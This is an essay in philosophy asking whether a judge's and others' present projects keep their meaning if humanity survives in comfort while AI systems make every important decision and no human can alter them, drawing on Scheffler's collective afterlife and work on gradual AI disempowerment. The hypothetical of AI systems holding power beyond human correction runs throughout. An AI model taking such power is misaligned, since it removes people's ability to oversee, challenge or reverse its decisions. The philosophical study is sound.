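# Would present projects keep their meaning if humanity survived but AI made the decisions?

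## The collective afterlife and a humanity that survives without deciding

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses the phrase "collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He believes that death ends a person for good, and he calls the religious idea the "personal afterlife". In *The Afterlife* (2012), his Tanner Lectures on Human Values at Berkeley, he argued that people depend on the collective afterlife far more than they notice. Much of what they do matters to them because they expect humanity to go on. If they learned that it was about to end, he thought, many of their activities would seem hardly worth the trouble.

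Scheffler compared a future with people to one without them. He did not examine an intermediate case, in which people live on in safety and comfort while artificial intelligence (AI) systems make every important decision.

A judge on a court of appeal has spent fifteen years working out, ruling by ruling, when the police may search a home. She learns that her great-grandchildren will have long and healthy lives, good friends and no money worries, but that no court, parliament or electorate of their time will be able to change a law. AI systems will settle what the law says, and they may keep her rulings or drop them. The people whose homes the police search this year still need her to get the next case right. But she also thought she was adding to a body of law that later judges would argue over, correct and extend, and no later judge will be able to do that. Has she lost anything that should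 change how she regards her work?

### Two ways for humanity to end

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Few people, he supposed, would be indifferent just because they would not be there to see it, so they must care about some things besides their own experiences. Few would calculate whether the end of the world was good on balance, although it would end torture and genocide as well as love and friendship. He took this as a sign that people want something other than the best total of consequences. They would feel dismay, partly because valuing a thing comes very close to wanting it to last.

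The dismay would spread to their work. Scheffler's main example is a scientist looking for a cure for cancer. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time, so the asteroid undermines the project in both ways. Scheffler says the project would become less important to her, meaning that she would see weaker reasons to pursue it, care less how it went, and be less sure that it was worth doing.

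Scheffler agreed that it is common sense to give up a goal one knows to be out of reach, but he thought this missed what was odd about the example. Cancer researchers already expect that they may die before a cure is found, and this does not discourage them. Their project could continue without them but would end if everyone else died.

The asteroid also kills everyone the scientist loves, which complicates the example. To avoid this, Scheffler borrowed the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years and humanity is dying out as the last generation ages. Nobody's life is cut short. James imagined a world of apathy, where even books, food and wine give little pleasure, and Scheffler found the broad picture believable. If he is right, people would be grieving over the absence of strangers who have no names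 or identities and whom they would never have met.

A sceptic might suspect that people dread extinction for a selfish reason, because the youngest would have nobody to feed and nurse them in old age. Scheffler answered by imagining caregiver robots, programmed in advance to keep them comfortable until they died. He found it incredible that people would then face extinction as calmly as they now face their own deaths. So he judged that comfort provided by machines would not make up for the missing generations. In the judge's future, machines also provide comfort, but new generations are still born.

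Scheffler drew what he called the afterlife conjecture from the two scenarios. It holds that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them. He found this plausible but did not claim to have proved it, so he stipulated that it was true and asked what would follow. His "we" covers only himself and whoever shares his attitudes, chiefly people who expect no life after death. Critics dispute how much anyone can learn from guesses of this kind.

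### Which activities would suffer

Scheffler thought that the loss of confidence would reach several sorts of activity, for different reasons:

- Work with a distant goal, such as cancer research or better protection against earthquakes, would fail to reach it.
- Creative and scholarly work often has an imagined future audience, and the audience would disappear.
- Taking part in a tradition is in part a way of keeping certain values and practices going, which nobody could do any longer.
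- Efforts on behalf of a nation or community aim at its survival and flourishing, and would come to nothing.
- Ordinary pleasures might suffer as well. Scheffler was less sure here. His thought was that people picture a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, and that a novel or an excellent meal may not offer the same rewards once the chain is about to break.

*The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short newspaper version of the argument, adds the example of a carpenter who cares about building things to last. The example is useful because his project is modest. He isn't trying to complete a discovery or impress the public, but he still counts on somebody using what he builds.

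In nearly all of these cases, Scheffler explained the loss by the absence of people, such as the patients, the readers or the next keepers of the tradition. Those people exist in the judge's future, so whether her work suffers must depend on what it needed them for.

### Three ways of depending on the future

Scheffler distinguished three theses about how what matters to people depends on the collective afterlife. Under the *attitudinal* dependency thesis, many things would matter less to people if they lost confidence in the collective afterlife. Under the *evaluative* thesis, those things are valuable only if there really will be later people. Under the *justificatory* thesis, people have good reason to let those things matter to them only if there will be later people.

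Suppose that humanity is about to die out, that your work no longer matters to you for this reason, and that a pill would make you believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. After you take it, your work will matter to you again. But Scheffler doubted that you would look forward to the pill as a way of making your work valuable again. He then imagined an all-powerful being who offers either the pill or a real future for humanity together with a justified belief in it. Most people, he thought, would not consider the two offers equally good. They would say that the pill left them mistaken in caring about their work. That reaction suggests they think the value of their work depends on what will actually happen, and that their belief about the future is only a guide to this.

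The afterlife conjecture supports the attitudinal thesis directly. It gives only indirect support to the claim that people *accept* the other two theses, and their acceptance wouldn't show that those theses are true. Perhaps the work would be as valuable as ever, and those who lost heart would be making a mistake. Scheffler found this hard to believe of cancer research but was less certain about intellectual work. If a historian in the infertile world lost faith in his planned study of Bulgarian military history, he might be wrong, or he might have discovered how much the study's value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler was drawn to both views.

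The same test applies to the judge, this time with a pill that would make her believe that her great-grandchildren will govern themselves. If she would take it gladly and think nothing was missing, her problem is low morale. If she would think it fooled her about her life's work, she believes the work's value depends on whether later people really have a say, though she might be wrong about that.

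Some goods, which may be called self-standing goods, have a worth that does not depend on what happens later. Relief from severe pain would matter as much in an infertile world as in this one. Friendship would also keep much of its importance, though Scheffler noted that friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and if those interests faded, the friendship might change in ways that are hard to predict.

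Games are a stranger exception. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square was already pointless, in the relevant sense, before the bad news, so the news doesn't make it more pointless. But people may enjoy games as a rest from things that really matter, and Scheffler wondered whether anyone would still want that rest if few such things remained.

### Sidelined humanity

The term *sidelined humanity* refers to the people in the judge's future. Five stipulations define the case, and most of them rule out other fears that could explain a person's dismay.

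- **People continue indefinitely.** This removes the asteroid, the infertility and any other form of extinction. Scheffler did not think that people need the species to be immortal; they need it to last for a healthy and indefinitely long period after their deaths, and here it does.
- **They are safe and comfortable.** Hunger and violence drop out. So does what Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls incapacitation, the loss of the power to build a good daily life with food, shelter and social connections.
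- **Their minds, friendships and private choices are intact.** Some fears about AI concern what it may do to a person's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered when they come away with a distorted picture of reality, or with value judgments and actions that are not authentically theirs. None of this happens to sidelined people. One who says that she is content has reached that opinion herself.
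- **No person and no human institution can alter what AI systems decide about law, the economy, science or inherited projects.** This is the feature under test. It also removes the fear of a human tyrant or a ruling clique, since nobody at all has a say. Bales calls this condition disenfranchisement, and his definition is strict: if even one human dictator were shaping civilisation by whim, humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised in his sense.
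- **Everyone alive today knows that this is coming.** Without this, the judge might carry on only because she had not heard, or because she hoped that the rumour was false. Scheffler conceded that reactions to his asteroid might vary with who else was in on the secret.

One fear is harder to set aside this way. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from domination, meaning illegitimate power over others, and notes a view on which the mere ability to control people counts as domination even if nobody uses it. Systems that decide all the law could presumably interfere in private life at any time. Even if the case stipulates that they never do, it can hardly stipulate away their ability to. Someone who recoils from the judge's future may therefore be objecting to life at the mercy of a stronger party. That objection is serious and easy to confuse with a worry about whether present projects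 keep their meaning, but it has little to do with that question.

The stipulations also leave open how well the AI systems decide. They might finish the cancer research in a year and preserve the judge's rulings more faithfully than any human court would. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists several similar scenarios that the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2017, including a "benevolent dictator", a superintelligence that governs and controls people for their own benefit, and a "protector god", whose help people may not notice. Sidelined humanity resembles both, except that its members run their private lives without interference.

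### What counts as disempowerment

The condition of sidelined people is usually called disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" and distinguishes two degrees of economic disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. In relative disempowerment, they keep considerable wealth and may live as well as before, but their part in economic decisions shrinks. Sidelined humanity is the extreme form of relative disempowerment, in which people have no part in any important decision, economic or otherwise.

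Kulveit and colleagues would probably doubt that a sidelined humanity would stay comfortable in practice. They argue that institutions have served people reasonably well because they needed people's labour and cooperation, and that once that need goes, even subsistence may be at risk. Their argument is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't change the philosophical question, because the case assumes comfort in order to isolate the effect of powerlessness. If sidelined people were also starving, nobody could tell whether someone judging the case was troubled by their powerlessness or by their hunger.

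Loss of influence also comes in levels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which discusses both Kulveit's account and Bales's, defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. Sidelined people have plenty of control in this sense. They decide whom to marry, what to cook and whether to learn the cello, and these plans generally succeed. But they cannot set a goal for a legal system or a science and see it carried out.

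In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people survive but humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of getting it back. According to the paper, this could happen amid material prosperity. Delegation, dependence or a temporary interruption of control does not qualify on its own. For example, a parliament that lets an AI system write the tax code keeps its power if it can throw the code out and replace the system.

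Sienicki and Sienicki also observe that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The judge's great-granddaughter might sit in the same court and sign rulings that change nothing. *Effective influence*, which sidelined humanity lacks, is the practical ability to change, challenge or reverse a decision. It does not require anyone to supervise every step or understand every component.

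These definitions do not settle how bad the condition would be. Bales mostly leaves that question aside. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledge that this requires a judgment about which forms of influence matter. If sidelining humanity would take meaning away from the work people are doing now, that would be a reason to think it bad even if it caused no suffering in the future.

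### Existence, flourishing or influence

The asteroid would prevent later people from existing, and so from living good lives or having any influence. Infertility would do the same more slowly. Because both scenarios remove all three things together, neither can show which of them present projects depend on. If humanity survives but AI makes the decisions, later people still exist and live comfortably but have no influence. Whether present projects would keep their meaning in that case depends on which of the three they need.

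The **existence condition** is the view that present projects keep their meaning as long as humanity survives. Parts of Scheffler's lectures suggest this view. In a note, he asked whether people care about the survival of human beings, of persons of any species, or of whoever shares their values. He thought that most people hope later generations will share their most important values. But he thought humanity's survival also matters to them apart from this hope, even though values will change in ways they cannot foresee and would not always welcome. On the existence condition, the judge can carry on as before because her great-grandchildren will be alive.

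The **flourishing condition** is stricter. It requires later people to lead what Scheffler called value-laden lives, in which they engage wholeheartedly in activities and relationships that they take to be valuable. He wrote that people form their values against the assumption that human life is a "thriving, ongoing enterprise", and *thriving* means more than *surviving*. Scheffler returns to the idea in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), where he argues that people's existing attachments give them strong reasons to want the generations to continue in conditions that favour human flourishing. Hilary Greaves, reviewing the book, lists these as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Comfort does not guarantee a value-laden life, and it is an open question whether people who decide nothing of consequence could lead one. It is therefore not immediately clear whether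 the judge's future meets the flourishing condition.

The **shaping condition** requires that later people also have effective influence over what becomes of the projects they inherit. Scheffler did not state this view. He came nearest when he said that in valuing things people "lay claim to the future", taking it on themselves to judge how it should unfold. That describes what the living do, whereas the shaping condition concerns what their successors must be able to do. If the condition is correct, the judge has lost something real, however happy her great-grandchildren are and however wisely the AI systems treat her rulings.

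The answer may differ from project to project. A carpenter's work may keep its meaning as long as somebody uses his table, while a judge's work keeps its meaning only if other people go on judging.

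## What reactions to imagined futures can show

Scheffler imagines people losing heart, infers from this what they value, and then infers what *is* valuable. Anyone who thinks that the judge has lost something reasons the same way. They picture AI systems settling the law, feel that her work has become hollow, and conclude that it has.

The reasoning can fail at any step. People might not lose heart, or they might lose heart for a reason other than the one Scheffler gives. Even if he is right about their reason, they might be wrong to lose heart.

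### Would people lose heart?

Scheffler admitted that guesses about one's attitudes in such remote circumstances are unreliable and impossible to verify. The book of his lectures, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), includes comments by four philosophers. Two of them, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, thought his guesses were too gloomy.

According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's notes on the book, Frankfurt objected that the thesis is empirical, so data might overturn it. He guessed that after learning that humanity would end, people would still value whatever they value for its own sake, including music, friendship and creative work. A painter could find a marvellous painting deeply satisfying even if nobody would be left to admire it a month after her death. Research towards a cure might be worth doing even if it would help no future patient. He thought losing the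 future might also do people some good by turning their attention to what is valuable in itself.

In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler responds by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll. Frankfurt knows that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, before any explorer finds it. Altshuler asks whether he would still write his reply to Scheffler, and suspects that most people would not. Someone can believe that philosophy is valuable and still see no point in producing more of it, especially since it is hard work. But as Altshuler acknowledges, the island takes away Frankfurt's living readers as well as his future ones. The example also leaves both sides relying on guesses about what people would do.

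Wolf agreed that confidence in humanity's future plays an enormous part in how people understand their activities. But she pointed out that many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something small to their own generation, and that looking after other people would still have a point. She expected people in a dying world to be unhappy but still have meaningful lives. If that is possible, the judge could be miserable about the news and still have work worth doing.

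*Valuing the "Afterlife"* (Hiller, 2023) reviews some of the conflicting research on how much people care about their successors. Economists and psychologists mostly agree that people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and humanity's record on climate change suggests the same. But psychologists have also found evidence for *generativity*, the concern for coming generations that Erik Erikson described in 1950 and thought especially marked in later life. Hiller also grants that what people buy may be a poor guide to what they value most deeply. This research doesn't settle the judge's case, because it doesn't separate the wish that later people live well from the wish that they have a say in decisions. A discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts when it comes later, and generativity is concern for successors in general.

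A mistaken prediction would not completely ruin the argument. If the judge says she would see less point in her work, she reveals something about how she understands it now, even if habit or stubbornness would keep her working. But the argument then depends on how well people know themselves.

### What the dismay would be about

Even if the dismay is real, we still have to find its cause. Scheffler imagines caregiver robots to rule out one possible cause, the fear of a neglected old age. Without the robots, that fear could spread beyond the youngest people. If they expected nobody to look after them, they might refuse to support their elders, who might then refuse to support theirs, until everyone had a selfish reason for dread.

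Hiller points out that people in P. D. James's novel hoard goods for their old age, so the social breakdown that Scheffler took from her partly reflects self-interest. The film version ends with the birth of a child while the fighting continues, which suggests that the lack of children was not the only problem.

Scheffler was sure that the robots would not restore people's calm, though he offered no evidence beyond his own conviction. The variant still matters for sidelined humanity, whose comfort is also guaranteed, because it suggests a method. Researchers could guarantee people what they would fear losing if their dismay were selfish, and see how much dismay remains. The variant does not settle how people would react to the judge's future, because the remaining dismay may be entirely about the missing generations, and in that future none is missing. Someone whom the robots did not console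 might therefore be fully consoled by knowing that their great-grandchildren would live in comfort.

Sympathy is another possible cause. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, notes that a person may be horrified by the grief, failed projects and constant awareness of death that the last generation will endure. Her distress is then about what other people will experience, and she need not think her own work depends on it. Similarly, someone who recoils from the judge's future may only be sorry for the great-grandchildren, whom he imagines as restless and humiliated.

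Wolf and Frankfurt raised a different doubt, about whether people are dismayed for others or for themselves. Scheffler had argued that the dismay shows the limits of egoism, because people would be more shaken to learn that no strangers will be born than they are to know that everyone now alive will die. Wolf and Frankfurt replied that it shows a self-regarding concern. As the philosopher Mark Johnston explains in a 2014 review of the book for *Boston Review*, if extinction would destroy my ability to care about my own life, I have a reason to hope, for my own sake, that it doesn't happen. That reason may apply only to the next few generations. Frankfurt also suggested, as *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reports, that people may want the species to continue just because natural selection has given them the desire.

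Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" does not matter much. His lectures had already said that the point was less about generosity than about dependence. He imagined choosing between an early death, after which humanity would survive, and a longer life as the only person on earth. He would choose the early death without hesitation, but mainly because he thought a solitary life would contain almost nothing of value. Scheffler credits Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, with a version that rules out avoiding solitude as a reason for choosing the early death. In this version, the longer life is spent among other people, and humanity perishes when that life ends.

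Whether the judge's concern is selfish makes little difference to her case, but another of Frankfurt's suggestions matters more. He asked what would happen to people's values if they had no contemporaries, and concluded that people need others to be aware of them in some way, now or later. If he is right, the judge loses nothing, because her great-grandchildren can still read and admire her rulings.

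### Mattering more and mattering at all

Scheffler's boldest claim is that, in one respect, the survival of humanity matters more to people than their own. Johnston objected that something does not matter more than the things people value just because they could not value those things without it. Otherwise the Big Bang would matter more to people than their families do.

Scheffler anticipated a version of this. He said that a lack of some mineral in the diet might cause people to lose confidence in their pursuits, but nobody would conclude that the mineral mattered more to them than their own lives. He thought later people were different because they matter to us in their own right, and we would see their absence as a *reason* for caring less about other things, whereas the missing mineral would only be a cause. This is a good answer to the charge that later people are mere background, but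 it doesn't show that they matter more than anyone now alive.

Johnston argued that showing this would require a fair comparison of the two losses. Scheffler's readers picture doomsday vividly, while the deaths of everyone they love remain a fact in the background. Johnston's version makes both losses vivid. Everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in sixty minutes. You can free them to live lives of normal length, but after the last of them has died, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity. But the future people vastly outnumber the people in the prison, so even a little general benevolence might lead you to choose humanity's survival.

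Johnston therefore tried another case, in which you are deeply connected to a tribe that makes up half of humanity and has become infertile. If the tribe perishes now, the other half will restore the population after four generations, and humanity will last for about three more. If you save the tribe, humanity will end a few generations after the tribe's last members die. Johnston didn't know what he would choose. He also suspected that people would predict better choices than they would really make. He thought the method stops working at about the point where the cases finally match.

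Hiller thinks that the comparison rests on a fallacy. People accept that everyone now alive will die, and they would be appalled if nobody came after them. Scheffler infers that they care more about later generations than about the living. But in the infertile world the living die *and* nobody follows, and it is this combination that appals people. Hiller uses made-up values to show what is missing:

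| | Later generations continue | No later generations |
|---|---|---|
| **The living go on indefinitely** | 11,000 | not considered |
| **The living die at the usual age** | 10,000 | 100 |

Value drops by 1,000 from the top to the bottom of the left-hand column, and by another 9,900 from left to right along the bottom row. Later generations therefore seem to be worth nearly ten times as much as the continued life of the living. This follows only if the values of the two goods add up, and Hiller gives an example in which they don't. A traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both fruits is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges 100, and having neither 0. By the same reasoning, the oranges are worth 100 and the apples 10. But the apples alone would also have kept her alive and been worth 100, so if she had lost the oranges first, the apples would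 have come out at 100 and the oranges at 10.

To find out what people value, one would have to ask about the case that has been left out. For example, one could tell people that they and later generations will both go on indefinitely, and then ask which they would give up if they had to choose. Hiller suspects that most would keep the people now living, but he calls this an armchair conjecture too and urges philosophers to work with social scientists.

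The judge's question doesn't depend on whether she cares more about human self-government than about her own life. Even if Johnston and Hiller are both right about that comparison, her work might still depend on later people having a say.

Sidelined humanity, which keeps existence and comfort but loses influence, is another empty cell in Hiller's table, because both of Scheffler's scenarios remove all three. If present projects would lose their meaning there, then existence and comfort are not enough to sustain it, whether or not the values of these goods add together. That result would not show what influence is worth by itself, since a vote might be worth very little to people who were starving.

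### Whether they would be right to lose heart

Scheffler draws conclusions about worth from people's attitudes by relying on his view that valuing something is partly believing it to be valuable. On this view, someone who stops valuing her work has also come to doubt its worth. Frankfurt rejected this. If he was right, a person could stop caring about her work without changing her mind about its worth, and her loss of heart would be evidence about her mood rather than about the work.

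Even if she has changed her mind, she may be mistaken. Wolf and Scheffler both discuss Alvy Singer, a character in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, who at nine gives up his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler found this funny because the end is billions of years away, but he thought Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after Alvy's own natural death. Scheffler was not sure that people have a reason for treating the two cases differently. He guessed that they cannot fit billions of years into the frame in which they judge what matters.

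Wolf found the difference troubling and drew the opposite lesson. Alvy has time and reason to do useful homework in either case. Wolf expected the approach of extinction to shake people badly, but according to *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* she thought they should eventually "snap out of it" and go on trying to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

One can even use the infertility scenario against Scheffler. People in a dying world might change what they pursue but still value things as strongly as before. A scholar could work on a problem that she knew nobody would ever solve, and regard the effort as a good use of her mind. The last survivors might find little worth doing, but that could be because they had nobody to talk to. Scheffler can't easily drop the scenario, because he needs it to show that the dismay caused by the asteroid is more than grief for loved ones. Still,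 the argument shows at most that people would find something to value, not that their earlier projects would be worth as much as they had thought.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people *ought* to react, and begins with a project that the loss of future generations seems not to affect. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it or discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks it would be misguided of her to value the sculpture less, because the same people will see it and enjoy it just as much, but grants that reasonable people disagree.

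Timmerman thinks people may rightly lament extinction even if it makes nobody's life worse overall, for two reasons. One is impartial. Most people justifiably expect the world to contain an enormous amount of future good, and with extinction it would contain far less. Some sorrow would likewise be fitting if people learned that a black hole would swallow a distant planet just before it produced hundreds of millions of years of happy and intelligent life, even though no existing person would be worse off.

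The other reason is personal. People build their lives around particular goods they have good reason to expect, such as having children, and may lose those goods even if others replace them. Timmerman's example is a family that spends years studying art for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go on bicycle tours and visit palaces instead, and although they have a better holiday than they would have had, they are right to be sorry about the Louvre.

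Other parts of a life can make up for a lost project in the same way. Suppose a young cancer researcher learns that, because of infertility, there will be no later patients. If she takes up other work and her life still has at least as much total value as she had expected, infertility has not made it worse overall. Timmerman thinks most people could manage this if they had many years left and society did not collapse. Most jobs already serve the living. A dying world would need more therapists, people could stop saving resources for posterity, and anyone with a moderate income to spare could save many lives by giving to effective charities.

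Some of this carries over to the judge. Future generations will still need their resources, but she could leave the bench and spend her remaining years defending the people whose homes the police are searching now. Her life might then be as good as she had hoped, but if she needed the new work to make up for a loss, her old project would still have lost something.

Timmerman's point about lament is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the judge's reaction. The judge had good reason to expect that later judges would take up her rulings, and she built her career on that expectation. Sadness would be fitting even if every ruling were worth as much as before, so her sadness alone can't show that her work has lost meaning.

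### A fair test of the judge's case

A fair test would compare two futures that differ only in who decides. The judge's great-grandchildren are equally healthy, safe and comfortable in each. The decisions are equally good, and people trust them equally. The law changes in the same ways, and the same rulings of hers survive. In one future, human judges and voters make these changes after arguing about them, and could have decided otherwise. In the other, AI systems make them and no human can alter the result.

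Holding the quality of decisions fixed matters because someone who prefers the human courts might otherwise just expect better law from them. Trust has to be considered separately, since people can dread decisions that are excellent.

Researchers should ask people how they would feel, whether they would still have strong reasons to continue their projects, and whether the work would still be worth doing. Asking the same questions about human extinction would show how people's responses to losing influence compare with their responses to humanity ending.

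Even then, several other things could produce a difference between the two futures:

- **Fear of mistreatment.** People may not believe that AI systems with so much power would keep anyone safe, whatever the description says. A tester could ask them afterwards how safe they took later people to be, and check whether those with more doubts also thought less of the judge's work.
- **Wounded pride.** It may hurt to think that machines do the judge's job better than she does. A further future would help here, in which AI systems are just as superior but only give advice, which people can reject. Pride suffers as much as before, but people keep effective influence. If her work seems equally hollow in that future, lack of influence is not what makes it so.
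- **Pity.** To deal with the sympathy that Cholbi describes, the description could add that the great-grandchildren have thought about their position and do not mind it.

The effect of changed expectations is harder to remove. Scheffler considered whether people in an infertile world might despair only from shock, because they had grown up believing that humanity would continue. He doubted it, and guessed that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the beginning.

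Altshuler argues that people's expectations shape which projects they take on, not only how shocked they are when those expectations fail. Knowing that they will die does not ruin people's projects, because they chose those projects as mortals. A fair comparison to doomsday would be immortals suddenly becoming mortal. If one of them had set out to record the extinction of every star, the news would ruin that project as surely as a doomsday asteroid would ruin cancer research.

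The judge, likewise, chose her project for a world in which people govern themselves. So a tester should also ask about a judge who has known since childhood that hers would be the last human court with any power. If her work seems hollow too, shock doesn't explain the reaction. If it seems fully worthwhile, the result is harder to interpret. A judge's work may never have needed later human judges, or this judge, knowing what was coming, may have taken up a different project under the same name, and only ever tried to treat the people in her court justly.

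## Whether later people need only exist

Suppose the judge learns that human beings will still be alive in two hundred years, but nothing about how they will live. Someone who accepts the existence condition has to say that this is enough for her work to keep its meaning, even if her descendants turn out to be prisoners. Two of Scheffler's critics have argued directly against this view, and it is doubtful that he held it himself.

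### Who has to survive, and how

In his note about whose survival matters, Scheffler imagined that human beings were about to disappear but that a new species of nonhuman person would emerge on earth. If this news restored people's confidence in what they were doing, then perhaps they had only needed persons of some sort to follow them. If it did not, perhaps they needed human beings, or perhaps they needed successors who shared their values and would try to keep their traditions going. In that last case human survival would not be necessary, since nonhumans who held those values might do just as well, nor would it be sufficient, since humans who lacked them would not help.

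Scheffler thought that human survival matters to people in its own right. The new species might be some consolation, but he doubted that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because it would not give people what he called a "personalized relation to the future". Someone who expects friends, children or a community to outlive her can picture a future world where she would still belong if she could somehow return.

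A humanity that survives but no longer makes the decisions does well on all of these points. The judge's great-grandchildren are human beings, and some of them may tell stories about her. They can share her belief that the police need a good reason to enter a home. They can also try to keep the traditions of her court alive, and Scheffler's note mentions only successors who *seek* to do such things. But the note is about who must come after us, not how they must live. Human survival can matter for its own sake and still not be enough for present projects to keep their meaning.

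Scheffler's lectures are ambiguous about whether later people must thrive or need only exist. He uses the word "thriving" when he describes what people take for granted, but when he says what they need for things to matter to them, he asks only that humanity have a future. He may have written "thriving" because people happen to picture the future that way, or because he thought no other kind of future would be enough.

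John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, added to Scheffler's definition of the collective afterlife a requirement that later people live in conditions roughly equivalent to present ones. He acknowledged that Scheffler and his critics disagree about the exact conditions, but thought it clear that later people must share at least some of our values, aspirations and needs, and must not live in abject misery. Sidelined people can easily meet that minimum. Whether their conditions are roughly equivalent to ours is harder to say, because they are safer than most people alive today but have no political power.

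### Four reasons for wanting the generations to continue

By 2018, in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler had made flourishing an explicit part of what people want for later generations. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, quotes a passage in which Scheffler explains that humanity's survival requires more than human beings existing at some time in the future, because each generation must come from the one before it in the familiar way.

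In their review of Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain that Scheffler distinguishes four kinds of reason to care about future generations and presents none of them as a moral duty. These reasons do not all require the same thing of later people.

People have reasons of *interest* because it is bad for them to lose valuable activities that depend on later people, such as medical research or the care of a cultural heritage. Scheffler also thought that projects that outlast a lifetime help people think more imaginatively about human societies "and the possibilities open to them". In the judge's future, research can still cure patients, and AI systems may look after the heritage better than any museum does. But human societies would have few possibilities that their members could choose. Nobody would be able to try the better ways of self-government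 that a political thinker imagines now.

Reasons of *love* come from a concern for humanity that goes beyond anyone's projects. Scheffler takes people's sadness at the thought of extinction as evidence of this concern, since people do not grieve for things they don't care about. Much depends on what people love when they love humanity. Wallace, a philosopher who discusses this part of the book, argues that they love a species that has sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings over its history, and not just a biological species. In a note, Wallace considers a possibility close to the judge's future, that social conditions might meet most people's basic needs and yet be hostile to real cultural achievement. Nietzsche had a similar worry. Even with those needs met, someone who loved humanity in Wallace's sense would then have reason to grieve. But the description of sidelined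 humanity doesn't imply that culture would decline. Its members can still write novels and symphonies, though nobody knows whether these would be good.

Reasons of *valuation* start from the link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. If humanity ends, friendship, beautiful singing and valuing itself will end too. Nyholm, in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life and What Happens After We Die*, summarises Scheffler's thought as the claim that there is no value without valuers. It therefore matters to the judge whether her great-grandchildren can still value the law as well as live under it.

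Reasons of *reciprocity* rest on the idea that the generations depend on each other. Later people depend on us for the world they inherit, and we depend on them for much of the worth of what we do and for our peace of mind. Meijers and Wolters find it hard to see how this dependence gives anyone a reason that is not partly moral. If later people do their part just by existing, sidelined people do it as well as anyone. But Nyholm mentions that later people also carry on our projects for us and continue to value what we found important. Sidelined people could do much less to carry on our projects.

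Meijers and Wolters suggest that love is the most basic of the four reasons, because people would hardly invest themselves in projects that outlast them if they did not already care about what comes later. If so, the four reasons together favour the flourishing condition, because someone who loves humanity, like someone who loves a child, wants it both to continue and to do well. Scheffler's word "flourishing" leaves open whether doing well includes having a say in decisions.

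The reviewers also suggest that people may owe it to their contemporaries to care for future generations. If people alive now cannot lead value-laden lives unless later people flourish, anyone who ruins the future harms the living too. The same reasoning would apply to influence. If the judge's work needs successors who have a say, people who hand every decision to AI systems harm her as well as her great-grandchildren.

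### Futures that would not help

In his Boston Review essay, Johnston argued that anyone who accepts Scheffler's reasoning must also accept that survival isn't enough, because people would lose heart at some kinds of survival as well as at extinction. He imagined a future in which Mafia-like families fight each other across the galaxy, another in which human beings are docile food for hungry aliens, and a third in which everyone does nothing but take part in reality shows. If the reaction to extinction shows that we need humanity to have a future, the reaction to these cases shows that we need it to have "a certain sort of future", with at least some value-laden lives in it. Johnston found a future without such lives just as demoralising as no future, and in some moods more so.

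In Johnston's examples, the aliens' livestock have no power, while the Mafia families have plenty and may decide the fate of planets. Yet the Mafia families' future seems about as worthless as the livestock's. So effective influence isn't enough to give present projects what they need, and anyone who defends the shaping condition has to require both influence and decent lives. The reality-show future is closest to the judge's. Its people are presumably safe and may be enjoying themselves. Johnston did not say who runs the shows, but that hardly seems to matter, because the future is depressing mainly because nobody does anything worth doing. Sidelined people who cook for each other, bring up children and play the cello are already doing better than that.

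Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, agrees with Johnston that survival is not enough but disagrees about what else is needed. He distinguishes *Brute Afterlifism*, the view that people can flourish only if future generations exist, from *Recursive Afterlifism*, the view that people can flourish only if those generations flourish too. The two views correspond closely to the existence and flourishing conditions.

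Kauppinen rejects both views with an example he calls a Reset Event. A natural catastrophe permanently destroys all traces of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies. Friendly animals or aliens happen to raise the babies, who form new communities with no link to the past. Their descendants may develop something like science and art, and may flourish. Kauppinen maintains that this prospect would justify about as much demoralisation as doomsday would.

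Crocker tells a similar story, in which space aliens kidnap the residents of Katmandu or Calgary and raise their descendants in total ignorance of human culture. He thinks that we would no longer have reasons of interest, valuation or reciprocity to care whether these descendants flourished, although love for members of our own species might remain. This seems a fairer verdict than Kauppinen's. Most people would surely choose the Reset Event over doomsday and take some comfort in knowing that people would still exist, even though the judge's rulings would be lost.

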